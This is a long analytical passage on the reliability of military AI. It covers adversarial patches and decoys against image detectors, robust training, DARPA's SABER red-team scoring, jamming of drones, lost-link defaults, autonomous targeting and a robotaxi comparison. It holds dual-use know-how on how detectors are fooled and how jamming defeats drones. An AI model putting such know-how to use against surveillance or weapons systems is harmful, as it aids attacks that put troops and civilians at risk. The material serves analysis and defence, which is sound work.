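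The story is one official's recollection, and it omits how well the system detected people who walked normally. A detector trained on a wider range of human movement might well recognise a somersaulting man. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. But the Marines needed only a day to find several methods that worked, and that speed is harder to dismiss as out of date.

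### RAND's doubts about laboratory attacks

Academic researchers have published thousands of papers on calculated attacks, in which a program computes how to alter an input so that a model gets it wrong. Armed forces need to know whether an enemy could use these attacks in the field. In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic work implies.

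In the study's scenario, Blue, the US military, uses cameras, imaging radar and equipment that intercepts radio messages to look for a valuable asset belonging to Red, its opponent. AI programs sift the data, another program combines their findings, and people review anything reported as a detection. Red can try to hide the asset or flood Blue with decoys, but the study tested only hiding.

The first experiment measured how much Red gains from inside knowledge. It used CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and a simple model that was right 73% of the time on unaltered pictures. When Red knew everything about the model, the attack cut its accuracy to 8%, slightly worse than random guessing. When Red had neither the training data nor the design and had to develop the attack on a substitute model, the accuracy of Blue's model still fell to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved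 only ten percentage points of accuracy. But Red could alter every pixel directly in these tests, which an enemy usually cannot do to a picture inside someone else's camera.

In the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep around an area of high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns called adversarial patches attached to it. The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were meant to fool. When the team pasted the patches into the images digitally, detection fell nearly to zero. The printed patches disrupted detection when the drone was low, but they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

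Surveillance aircraft may watch from much farther away. At a plausible distance of 250 kilometres, Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields. A patch that large could protect only something that seldom moves, and Blue could add it to the training data after spotting it. Red also cannot choose Blue's viewing angle.

Their argument about moving vehicles is less convincing. They calculate that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, Blue's software would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the report acknowledges in a note. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works at one angle will probably keep working for as long as the camera keeps that angle. The gaps between identifications could be much longer than 3.3 seconds.

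The radar and audio tests suggest that crude methods often work as well as clever ones. Small reflectors show up as bright spots on radar images. In a simulation, placing them on vehicles cut a vehicle detector's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought the score back to 56%. Reflectors also attract attention, a drawback for anyone trying to hide.

In the audio test, a program identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. A calculated attack reduced this to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the calculated attack, which was designed to fool transcription programs, not speaker identification. Even so, static costs almost nothing and requires no study of Blue's software. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about transmitters that can put false information into a radar image. If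 Red can fool both the people and the AI, it has little reason to limit itself to a signal that fools only the AI.

They also argue that combining sensors makes attacks harder, because a printed patch would not fool a radar. This holds if the software that combines the sensor readings handles disagreements between them well, and they warn that a simple majority vote may not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues did not study attacks delivered through Blue's own networks, because these require a cyberattack first, and an enemy who has succeeded in one can do more destructive things than alter pictures. Such an enemy might still prefer to alter pictures if he wants Blue to keep trusting the system. He could alter the data directly, so neither distance nor viewing angle would protect the system.

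### Physical attacks at close range

The objection about distance is weaker at close range, where printed patches work better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patch in varied light, at several angles and at distances of up to nine metres. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 60% at close range and 85% at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect over that distance. This fits RAND's finding. One defence that did well on digital images did worse than many others on printed patches, which shows that laboratory results can mislead defenders.

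Other tests have found stronger effects. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a surveillance system accurately located volunteers but, by the researchers' account, failed to detect them when they wore printed patterns. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detection from above, found a printed patch nearly as effective as a digital one. An undefended model's confidence in the object was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

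These results contradict RAND's less than they seem to, because the conditions differ. A security camera may be a few metres from the person it should detect, while a surveillance aircraft may be many kilometres from its target. A drone may use terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers it through the last part of its flight. That part starts some way from the target and ends very close to it, so RAND's argument about football fields does not apply in the final seconds. But the drone's view of the target changes quickly as it approaches, and a pattern would have to keep working through those changes. The tests above do not show which effect is greater.

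Many published attacks have been tested only in conditions far from those of a battlefield. *ColorFD* (2026) reports a physical test of an attack on overhead detectors, but the targets were four alloy model aircraft photographed by a fixed camera. *R-PGA* (2026) designed patterns for whole vehicles that cut average precision to about 7% in simulated scenes. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that methods for evaluating physical attacks have not kept up with the design of new attacks. Simulations and table-top models suggest which weaknesses to look for, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a moving camera in dust and changing light.

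### Why decoys need no knowledge of the model

A decoy is a copy of the object the detector looks for. To build a decoy missile launcher, an opponent needs to know what a real one looks like, as he will if he owns one, but he doesn't need to know anything about the detector's software. RAND left decoys to future work, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose an opponent has 20 launchers and puts out 80 decoys, and a detector reports 90% of each as launchers. It produces 18 correct reports and 72 false ones, so only one report in five is correct. If Blue's analysts can check 30 reports a day, they will find about six launchers on the first day, instead of the 18 they would have found without the decoys.

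Improving the detector does not help much, because the decoys share the features it was trained to find. If it reported 99% of launchers and 99% of decoys, four reports in five would still be false. Blue needs information that the decoys do not imitate, such as engine heat or tracks left by a moving vehicle. The opponent can then add heaters to the decoys, at some cost, and Blue can look for another difference.

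Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms may occupy so many of Blue's people that Blue has to ignore the AI system. They also note that decoys have a drawback for Red, because once analysts have identified some, Blue can immediately retrain the system on them as labelled examples. Concealment doesn't give Blue such examples, since analysts don't review objects that the system failed to detect.

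### What robust training buys and costs

Developers can prepare a model for altered inputs through adversarial training, also called robust training. For each training image, the program searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to get the altered image right. In effect, this trains the model on the worst-case formula instead of the average. The developers have to choose A(x), the set of altered images to search, in advance. In most research, it contains every version of the picture in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than a few steps on a scale of 255, which leaves out physical disguises such as a cardboard box.

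Robust training makes models much harder to fool within those limits, but they are still far from reliable. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models by their accuracy on unaltered images and on images altered by a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the models were right on 82% to 94% of unaltered images and 27% to 64% of altered ones. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, they scored 50% to 84% on unaltered images and 26% to 64% on altered ones, while an ordinary reference model scored 93.58% on unaltered images. Differences in design could explain part of that last gap, but robust models still scored substantially lower on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design.

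As developers add protection against altered inputs, a model soon loses more accuracy on ordinary inputs than it gains on altered ones. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 test in which developers trained a model against a stronger attacker than usual. Accuracy on altered images rose from about 50.7% to 51%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3 to 4.5 percentage points.

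Whether a robust model is a better choice than an ordinary one depends on how often the opponent attacks. Suppose the ordinary model is right on 95% of unaltered images and 5% of altered ones, and the robust model is right on 85% and 50%. The ordinary model is more accurate overall if fewer than about 18% of images are altered, and the robust model is more accurate above that share. But the opponent decides the share, and he is more likely to alter images if he knows that Blue chose the ordinary model.

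*ARMOR* shows that robust training can work against physical patches too. Its robust model kept a confidence of 0.75 in an object carrying a printed patch, compared with 0.38 for a model that had only been fine-tuned. In motion-blur tests with palm-sized toy cars, the robust model again resisted the patches but did worse than the other models when there was no patch. The researchers suspect that it had learned to rely on details of the cars that blur changes. If so, the defence made the model more sensitive to motion blur, an ordinary distribution shift that is likely on a battlefield because vehicles there often drive fast.

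### DARPA's attempt to measure the risk

DARPA has paid for research on adversarial attacks since at least 2019, when it announced its GARD programme. Its current programme, SABER, is meant to find out how such attacks would affect military machines in use. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated such an attack in an operational setting, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers had complete control of the data and full access to the AI.

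RAND and DARPA agree about this gap between laboratory and field, but RAND infers that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller threat than they appear, while DARPA treats the threat as unmeasured, partly because an enemy could combine methods. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, says that people have concentrated too much on the model, when sensors, data links and the surroundings are also open to attack. For example, an enemy might jam a drone's link to its operator, leaving the drone dependent on a camera that the enemy can mislead. RAND tested cameras, radar and audio separately, so it could not have measured the effect of such a combination.

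SABER will use a red team, a group that plays the enemy, against an autonomous ground vehicle and then against a drone, with nine months of exercises for each. Bastian proposes to score the red team as follows:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The three θ values are weights that add up to one. A high R means the red team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply, so the score is related to what an opponent can afford.

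R depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed and scores 0.2 for both time and cost gets an R of about 3.3. An attack that takes no time, costs nothing and does no harm would get 3.0, so an operator would need to see the damage separately from the combined score.

SABER offers a way to measure the risk, but no exercise results appear to be public yet, and the contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests.

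### Why accident statistics cannot predict an opponent's choices

If a machine runs for 3,000 hours without a certain kind of failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once in 1,000 hours, provided that future hours resemble past ones.

When an opponent is involved, the frequency of a rare condition may change whenever the classifier does, because his choices depend on what he stands to gain. In the earlier example, moving a truck from the common condition to the rare one raises its chance of being missed from 1% to 90%. If detection usually means losing the truck, a crew will go to considerable trouble to move it. After the developers raise the detection rate in the rare condition to 60%, the same move raises the chance of a miss only to 40%, and some crews may decide it isn't worth the effort. They may then look for another condition that nobody has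 tested. Records from the old version don't show how much the frequency will change.

A lack of observed attacks may also mean that the opponent is waiting. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if Blue discovers it, because Blue can then retrain. An opponent with a good attack should therefore save it for when it matters. Until then, Blue's failure statistics would look the same as if the opponent had no attack.

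Failures caused by an opponent also spread differently from accidental ones. A skid on one icy road does not make a skid on another more likely, unless the same weather covers both. But if one crew discovers that a pattern hides a truck, it can radio every other crew, and all the drones that carry the same model will start to miss trucks together. An average over past flights does not predict this, and adding drones with the same software does not help.

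Zhang and colleagues recommend a threat assessment for each system instead of a failure rate. The assessment covers whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, how he could plausibly affect the AI's outputs, how Blue could respond, and what resources each side would need. The answers depend on intelligence about the enemy as well as on tests, and they can change when he learns something new about the system.

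## Operating without satellite navigation, data links or remote computing

An opponent who cannot fool a drone's camera may still be able to disrupt the drone through electronic warfare, which means jamming, faking or intercepting radio signals. The onboard model remains as accurate as before, but the drone can lose its position fix, its link to its operator and its access to any remote computer that was doing part of the work.

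### What each step of a mission takes from outside

Most of the public evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones. War on the Rocks describes the usual type as a four-propeller craft, seven to twelve inches along each side, whose operator wears goggles showing the view from its front camera. Most FPV drones fly into their target and explode. Other drones scout and return, or fly hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target. The table breaks a mission into five steps.

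| Step | What it takes from outside | What jamming removes | What the software must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Satellite signals and a current map | The drone's position | Estimate position from motion sensors and the camera |
| Search | A video link to the operator | The operator's view | Scan the images for objects |
| Identify | A person, or a larger model on a remote computer | The second opinion | Classify the object with the onboard model alone |
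| Decide | Orders, news of friendly troops and a person's approval | All three | Apply rules that people wrote before launch |
| Strike or return | Steering commands, or satellite signals for the way home | Both | Follow the target, or find a way back |

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver can report that it has no position. Fake signals are harder to detect. Kyiv Post explains that an artillery shell that receives them calculates a false position and drifts off course.

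Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, but the errors accumulate. A heading error of one degree puts it about 350 metres off course after 20 kilometres. A camera can correct this drift. According to an industry representative in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, some Ukrainian long-range drones compare the ground below with stored satellite and terrain data, which helps them cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare 60 kilometres wide.

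Camera navigation also works only under certain conditions. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera could pick out too few features on the ground from higher up. The company says it has since raised the limit to 300 metres. Fresh snow could hide those features, and heavy shelling may change a town so much that it no longer matches its stored image.

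The link between a drone and its operator can fail for several reasons. CSIS reports that Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each with a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use larger jammers to cover wide areas. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones. A lost link is therefore weak evidence that an enemy is nearby. The portable jammers disrupt an operator's control the most because they cut the link during the final approach, when the operator has the best view of the target.

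Drones differ in which parts of a flight software controls. An FPV operator flies most of the route by hand, and software may take over near the target. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route on its own, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual. Calling both drones "autonomous" would hide that a software error in the last few seconds is mainly a risk for the FPV drone.

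### How jamming removes the person who would catch an error

Jamming makes autonomy attractive because a drone that can finish its task alone doesn't need a data link. But jamming also stops the operator from seeing or correcting the software's decisions, so the drone relies most on its software when nobody can check those decisions.

The detector from the refugee-road example shows how much losing human review can matter. It raised 9 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms were right. Suppose a person reviews each alarm over the data link and approves 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. About 8.6 correct alarms and 5 false ones remain, so 63% of the approved alarms are right. If the link fails and the drone acts on every alarm, the figure returns to 15%, although the detector has not changed. If the drone takes no action without approval, it makes no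 false strikes but also misses every military vehicle.

This example assumes that the link fails at random. But a unit that protects its equipment with a jammer may also use nets and decoys. The person would then be cut off when the detector is most likely to be wrong, so an estimate based on the link's average availability would overstate the system's safety.

Designers often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who takes part in the critical decision, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons manufacturer Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company uses both. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs human approval has to stop or give up, while a drone that only allows a veto carries on and the operator can no longer stop it.

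An expert quoted by UNN says that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could lead it to threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expects that operators will still be needed, at least to guide a drone into the right area before it begins to search by itself. This would limit the number of wrong objects it could encounter.

A fibre-optic cable can keep a person in control of a drone, because radio jamming does not affect it. In 2024, Russia began using drones that unwind up to 20 kilometres of glass fibre behind them. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, a Hungarian article on autonomous weapons, notes that a cable can cost $500, often more than the drone itself, and that its weight reduces the load of explosives or sensors the drone can carry. Ukrainian units have also followed fibres back to Russian drone bases. Qubit calls the cable a dead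 end, which seems too strong, because within its range it preserves human control that an autonomous drone would lack.

### Where the drone hit rates come from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Its study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but by its own ranges the new rate could be 3.5 to 8 times the old one. It also says that one or two drones can now often do what used to take eight or nine. This roughly matches the reported success rates, since a 12% rate means about eight drones per hit, but both claims may come from the same people.

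These figures do not isolate the effect of jamming. Operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10–15% of missions, or 30–50% with highly skilled operators, and blamed signal delays, bad weather and moving targets as well as electronic warfare. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing unskilled steering. A success rate of 70–80% is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a highly skilled operator.

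The standard for success is also loose. CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expect the software to hit within a "reasonable radius", which may mean somewhere on a tank but not its weakest point. A hit that disables a tank is less valuable if the crew can repair it. CSIS doesn't report how many flights the percentages are based on, and some of the manufacturers it interviewed sell the equipment. A better test would be to install the software on a randomly chosen half of a batch of drones and send both halves against similar targets in the same sector.

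Qubit reports different hit rates for Ukrainian FPV operators, about 40–60% in favourable conditions in 2023 and below 20–30% in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. It gives no source for these rates. Readers could easily attribute them to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, because Qubit cites it in the preceding sentence. However, that citation covers only an estimate that Ukraine loses about 10,000 drones a month. Qubit also compares good conditions in one year with bad conditions in the next, so the drop reflects a change of both date and place.

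The figure of 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost per month comes from RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report on Russian tactics, which also estimates that Russia had about one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. UAS Vision traces the figure to three unnamed Ukrainian officers whom RUSI interviewed in April and May of that year. Calculating a loss rate would require the number of flights, since 10,000 losses would be half of 20,000 monthly missions but a tenth of 100,000. Qubit says that jamming caused most of the losses, but the sentence in *Meatgrinder* gives only the total.

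According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Ukrainian officers told RUSI for a later study that about 10% of long-range drones reach their targets in attacks on well-defended sites. Guns and missiles stop some of the drones that don't arrive, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of jamming alone and isn't comparable with FPV hit rates.

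### Excalibur, a navigation failure without machine learning

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. It has no trained model that could misread an image, so its record in Ukraine shows what jamming alone can do to a weapon.

The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command prepared between autumn 2023 and April 2024. In them, the command reported that more than 50% of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but that the rate fell below 10% over the following months, which it blamed on Russian jamming. Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, adds that the reports covered nearly 3,000 shells on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate started at 55%.

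The large drop is good evidence that something went badly wrong, but the final figure is imprecise. According to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many of the impacts were not observed. For example, if crews fired 100 shells and observers saw 40 land, 4 of them on target, the observed hit rate would be 10%. The true rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all the unobserved shells missed, to 64%, if they all hit. The assessments also cannot show that satellite jamming caused the whole drop. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that other Western guided shells, some of which don't use satellite navigation, also became less effective for reasons nobody could explain.

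Other satellite-guided weapons did better or recovered for a time, so a single figure for the whole group would hide this variation. Russian jamming reduced the accuracy of JDAM bombs within weeks of their introduction in February 2023, and some missed by as much as 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May, but Russia increased its countermeasures. Hit rates reached a low in July, but the overall rate was above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 bombs dropped by Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets, according to the same documents, but officials said that a ground-launched version proved ineffective.

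The same miss matters more for some targets than for others. Jamming can make a HIMARS rocket miss its aim point by 15 metres or more. The rocket may still damage a large depot, but one Ukrainian official pointed out that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water.

Storm Shadow cruise missiles are less vulnerable to the loss of satellite navigation because they have two other ways to navigate, one of which compares the terrain with a stored map. A backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main system. For example, a second satellite receiver would offer little protection against a jammer that blocks both.

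### Steering after the link is lost

Terminal guidance keeps a drone on course to its target when the link is lost nearby. In the simplest form, the operator finds a vehicle on the screen and confirms it as the target, then software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, one algorithm tracked the vehicle from one video frame to the next, another controlled the flight, and a neural network kept adjusting the vehicle's outline.

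A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour takes about 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, a plausible range for a portable jammer. A truck driving at 64 kilometres an hour covers almost as much ground in that time, so the software has to track the truck rather than fly to where the operator last saw it. Tracking the truck is much easier than finding it, because each frame looks much like the one before. But smoke or a passing vehicle may still make the tracker switch to the wrong object. The operator also cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck.

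Amy McAuliffe, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, describes a case from November 2025 in an article that Salon republished. An operator selected a target, the link failed, and the software of a Ukrainian FPV drone guided it into what was probably a Russian tank. Reliability is hard to measure in such cases because the last seconds of video are usually lost when the link fails, and developers may never learn what the drone hit.

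Manufacturers supply most of the detailed performance claims. ZIR System says its software locks on to targets from one kilometre away and strikes within about 90 centimetres of the aim point. VGI-9, another guidance system, can reportedly hit targets moving at 80 kilometres an hour. These claims may be true in the manufacturers' test conditions, but they don't cover how often the software loses its target in rain or smoke. CSIS claims that AI software counters decoys, but also lists them among the things that confuse both target-recognition software and people.

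Drones with such features were still rare in CSIS's data. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. If units saved them for suitable targets or gave them to their best crews, the early results may look better than results from general use would.

### When software chooses the target

Software that only tracks a target chosen by a person can make fewer kinds of error than software that also chooses the target. Russia's V2U drone appears to choose its own targets. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software in recovered V2Us, and the drones recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator. Salon reports that the drone's systems are set up to select and attack targets without help after launch.

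This analysis of the V2U comes from the opposing side in the war, but it is based on physical wreckage as well as statements. The missing radio is good evidence that an operator could not correct the drone in flight, but it does not show how accurate the drone is. Estimating how often the V2U picks the right target would require knowing what it was meant to attack and what it flew past, and wreckage rarely shows either.

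In July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. People had selected the station as the target area, and the onboard software picked the exact aim point. The software may have done what its developers intended, so the deaths don't show that it malfunctioned. A more accurate model would not have corrected the choice of a petrol station. But if the operators expected the software to detect civilians and abort the strike, they relied on it for a judgement that choosing an aim point does not require. An investigator would need to know what sensor data the software received, which objects it could recognise, and whether it could do anything other than strike.

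Ukraine makes similar claims about its own weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out strikes on occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio connection. He did not date the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Earlier reports described fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but according to other reports people had preprogrammed them, so it is unclear whether the software selected any targets.

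### Why the best models do not fit on small drones

A drone that has to identify targets alone needs a model that fits in the memory of a computer it can carry and power, which may rule out the most capable models. A small image detector with ten million adjustable values needs about 10 megabytes at one byte per value. A large general-purpose model may have hundreds of billions of values and need hundreds of gigabytes. The chips to run it are heavier and use more electricity, which shortens the flight or leaves less room for other equipment.

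A model must also run fast enough for its task. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour moves about 70 centimetres between frames if its detector processes 30 frames a second. If a larger model takes two seconds to produce an output, the drone moves 40 metres in that time. That delay may not matter for choosing which village to search, but it is far too long for steering around a tree.

CSIS found that Ukrainian developers mostly train small models on small datasets, which lets them use cheap chips and retrain quickly. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry also found small specialised models much more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive one. But a specialised model works only in a narrow range of conditions. The same team first trained its models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, and these became less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the roads emptied.

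A drone can send its images to a large model on a remote computer and use its onboard model when the link fails. Suppose the remote model is right 95% of the time and the onboard model 80%, and the link works for 70% of decisions. The combined accuracy is 90.5%. If an opponent can jam the link around all the equipment they want to protect, accuracy on that equipment drops to 80%. A buyer should therefore ask for the onboard model's accuracy separately, because an opponent can force the drone to rely on that model.

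*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that small models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions on a real battlefield. Larger general-purpose models can make decisions that depend on context, but they are too slow for many tasks and have not yet performed reliably in variable conditions. The paper predicts that armed forces will first run sophisticated autonomy on remote computers and on a few large, expensive drones, while mass-produced drones carry more limited software.

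GovAI estimates that models as capable as the best available when it wrote will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes that hardware limits and the trend towards more efficient models continue. It covers only whether a drone could physically carry the model. For the drone to be reliable, the model would also have to become fast enough and learn to do the drone's tasks well. GovAI advises the US military to keep training and maintaining a large number of drone pilots. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement".

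An enemy who captures a drone may be able to steal the model running on it. GovAI notes that leading AI companies may refuse to let armed forces run their models in combat zones for this reason. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to make it harder to copy. Encryption may do less to stop an opponent from fooling the model, since in RAND's laboratory test an attacker with no inside knowledge of the model did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge.

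### Generative AI in weapons

Most general-purpose models are generative, meaning that they produce text, images or other content in response to an input. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that this technology is highly unsuitable for weapons. Her main concern is agentic AI, by which she means AI that makes a plan and carries it out through a physical device.

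Her case rests on both how unpredictable a system is and how much harm it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner can choose its path almost at random because a bad choice hurts nobody, whereas a weapon that uses a generative model is both highly unpredictable and highly dangerous. She argues that generative models invent false answers, reason poorly about spatial relationships, make mistakes in mathematics and cannot check whether they have done a task correctly. She also thinks weapons move too fast for people to supervise directly, so people would have to certify the AI by testing it thoroughly beforehand. She doesn't propose a ban, because the same AI has many civilian uses.

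Much of her evidence about what the models can do is old. She cites studies from 2023 and 2024 on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that developers have replaced several times since. She also reports that generative AI scores at most 53% on spatial reasoning tasks, but that figure comes from a 2023 paper about text-to-image programs. These results cannot show how well a current model would read a map or calculate a route.

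The argument from unpredictability depends less on the age of the model, but it needs some qualification. Developers can remove most of the randomness by making a generative model produce its most probable output every time. Errors then become easier to reproduce but not easier to foresee, because a slightly different image may still produce a very different answer, and no test can cover every image. Ordinary detectors have this weakness too, but a generative model that can write any plan can be wrong in many more ways than a detector that can only output "truck" or "launcher".

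A model's ability to check its own plans matters more under jamming, because once the data link fails, no person or other program can catch a mistake the model misses.

GovAI is more favourable to the technology and recommends that AI companies consider supporting safe and effective models for drones, partly because the US military might otherwise have to use Chinese models or less reliable American ones. Both GovAI and Cummings want tests under realistic conditions, but they disagree on whether a general model's broader knowledge could eventually make it safer than a narrow one in unfamiliar scenes. A field trial could help settle this by giving both kinds of model the same unfamiliar scenes and counting each one's harmful errors.

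### What a drone should do when the link fails

Before launch, someone has to decide what the drone will do if it loses contact. The usual choices are to return, loiter (circle or hover while waiting for the signal), land or continue.

| Default | When it works well | When it causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone still knows its position and the route home is safe | Satellite navigation has failed too, or the enemy follows the drone to its crew |
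| Loiter | The interruption is short | The battery runs down, or air defences have time to fire |
| Land | The ground below is friendly and empty | The enemy recovers the drone, or it comes down with explosives among civilians |
| Continue | The jammed zone is small, or a person has already confirmed the target | The scene has changed, or the drone flies beyond the area it was meant to search |

When a drone loses its data link, the best response depends on why the link failed, which the drone often cannot determine. If a hill is blocking the signal, flying on for a few seconds may restore it. If the antenna has broken, neither waiting nor flying on will help. If an enemy is jamming the link, flying on may take the drone either out of the jammed zone or towards the target, depending on the jammer's size and position.

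VGI-9 has a version of "continue" that its users call cruise control. When interference begins, the operator switches it on, and the drone holds its altitude, speed and direction until it has passed the jammed zone. A drone that keeps a fixed altitude can fly into a hillside, so CSIS's claim that this mode ensures the drone does not crash holds only over fairly flat ground without obstacles. The operator also needs enough warning to switch the mode on before the link fails completely.

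Pulling over can do harm when the software has misread the situation, although it is a sensible default in most emergencies. Cummings describes a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco that braked hard for a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, but still hit her. The taxi failed to detect her underneath it and then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injury worse.

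Developers can set different defaults for lost contact at different stages of a mission. A scout drone might return if it loses contact before it finds anything, while an attack drone might continue only if a person has already confirmed the target, and only for a few seconds. This time limit reduces the chance that the scene will change before impact, but it also makes some drones abandon targets they would have hit. Developers also need to decide where an armed drone goes when the time runs out.

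An opponent who learns what a drone does by default when it loses contact can trigger that behavior on purpose. If every drone returns, a jammer can protect a position without destroying any of them. If they land, the opponent may collect them and study their software. Units could vary the default between flights to make it less predictable, but friendly troops would then also find it harder to predict.

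## Self-driving cars as a comparison

A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) has to act with nobody at the controls, like a drone that has lost its data link. Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and US operators must report their crashes to the federal government, so the public data on them is much better than for any military system. But a robotaxi company gets its results in conditions it can largely choose or pay for, and an army at the front usually can't do either.

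### What keeps a robotaxi reliable

The largest US operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts its fleet at more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. Engineers class these as Level 4, which means the cars do all the driving without a person on board, but only within their operating envelope. Until the end of 2024, for example, Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways.

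Engineers also map the roads in advance. *Challenges for the U.S. Military in Designing and Deploying Self-Driving Vehicles* (Anderson, 2016) explains that Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, started each trip with an extremely detailed map made with several kinds of sensor. The software could look for differences between the map and the scene, such as a pedestrian or a bicycle, instead of interpreting the whole scene from scratch. Anderson points out that armed forces can't always map the roads before a fight.

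Robotaxis combine cameras with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If two sensors each missed 1% of obstacles and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. In practice the misses are partly related. Cummings reports that Waymo cars have run into poles, gates and flooded roads. Lidar has trouble with long, thin objects and cannot measure the depth of water, which a camera may not be able to judge either.

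When a car is unsure, remote staff can look at its video and advise it. If one car makes a mistake, engineers can correct the software for the whole fleet. This is a great advantage over human drivers, who mostly learn from their own mistakes. However, companies often don't share these lessons with each other. Cummings contrasts this with commercial aviation in the 1990s, when companies shared accident reports and so solved many of the problems that came with new automation.

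If all else fails, the car can stop. Engineers call a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the term only means a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk does not have to be minimal.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police reports and mileage on the same kinds of road in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people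 do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

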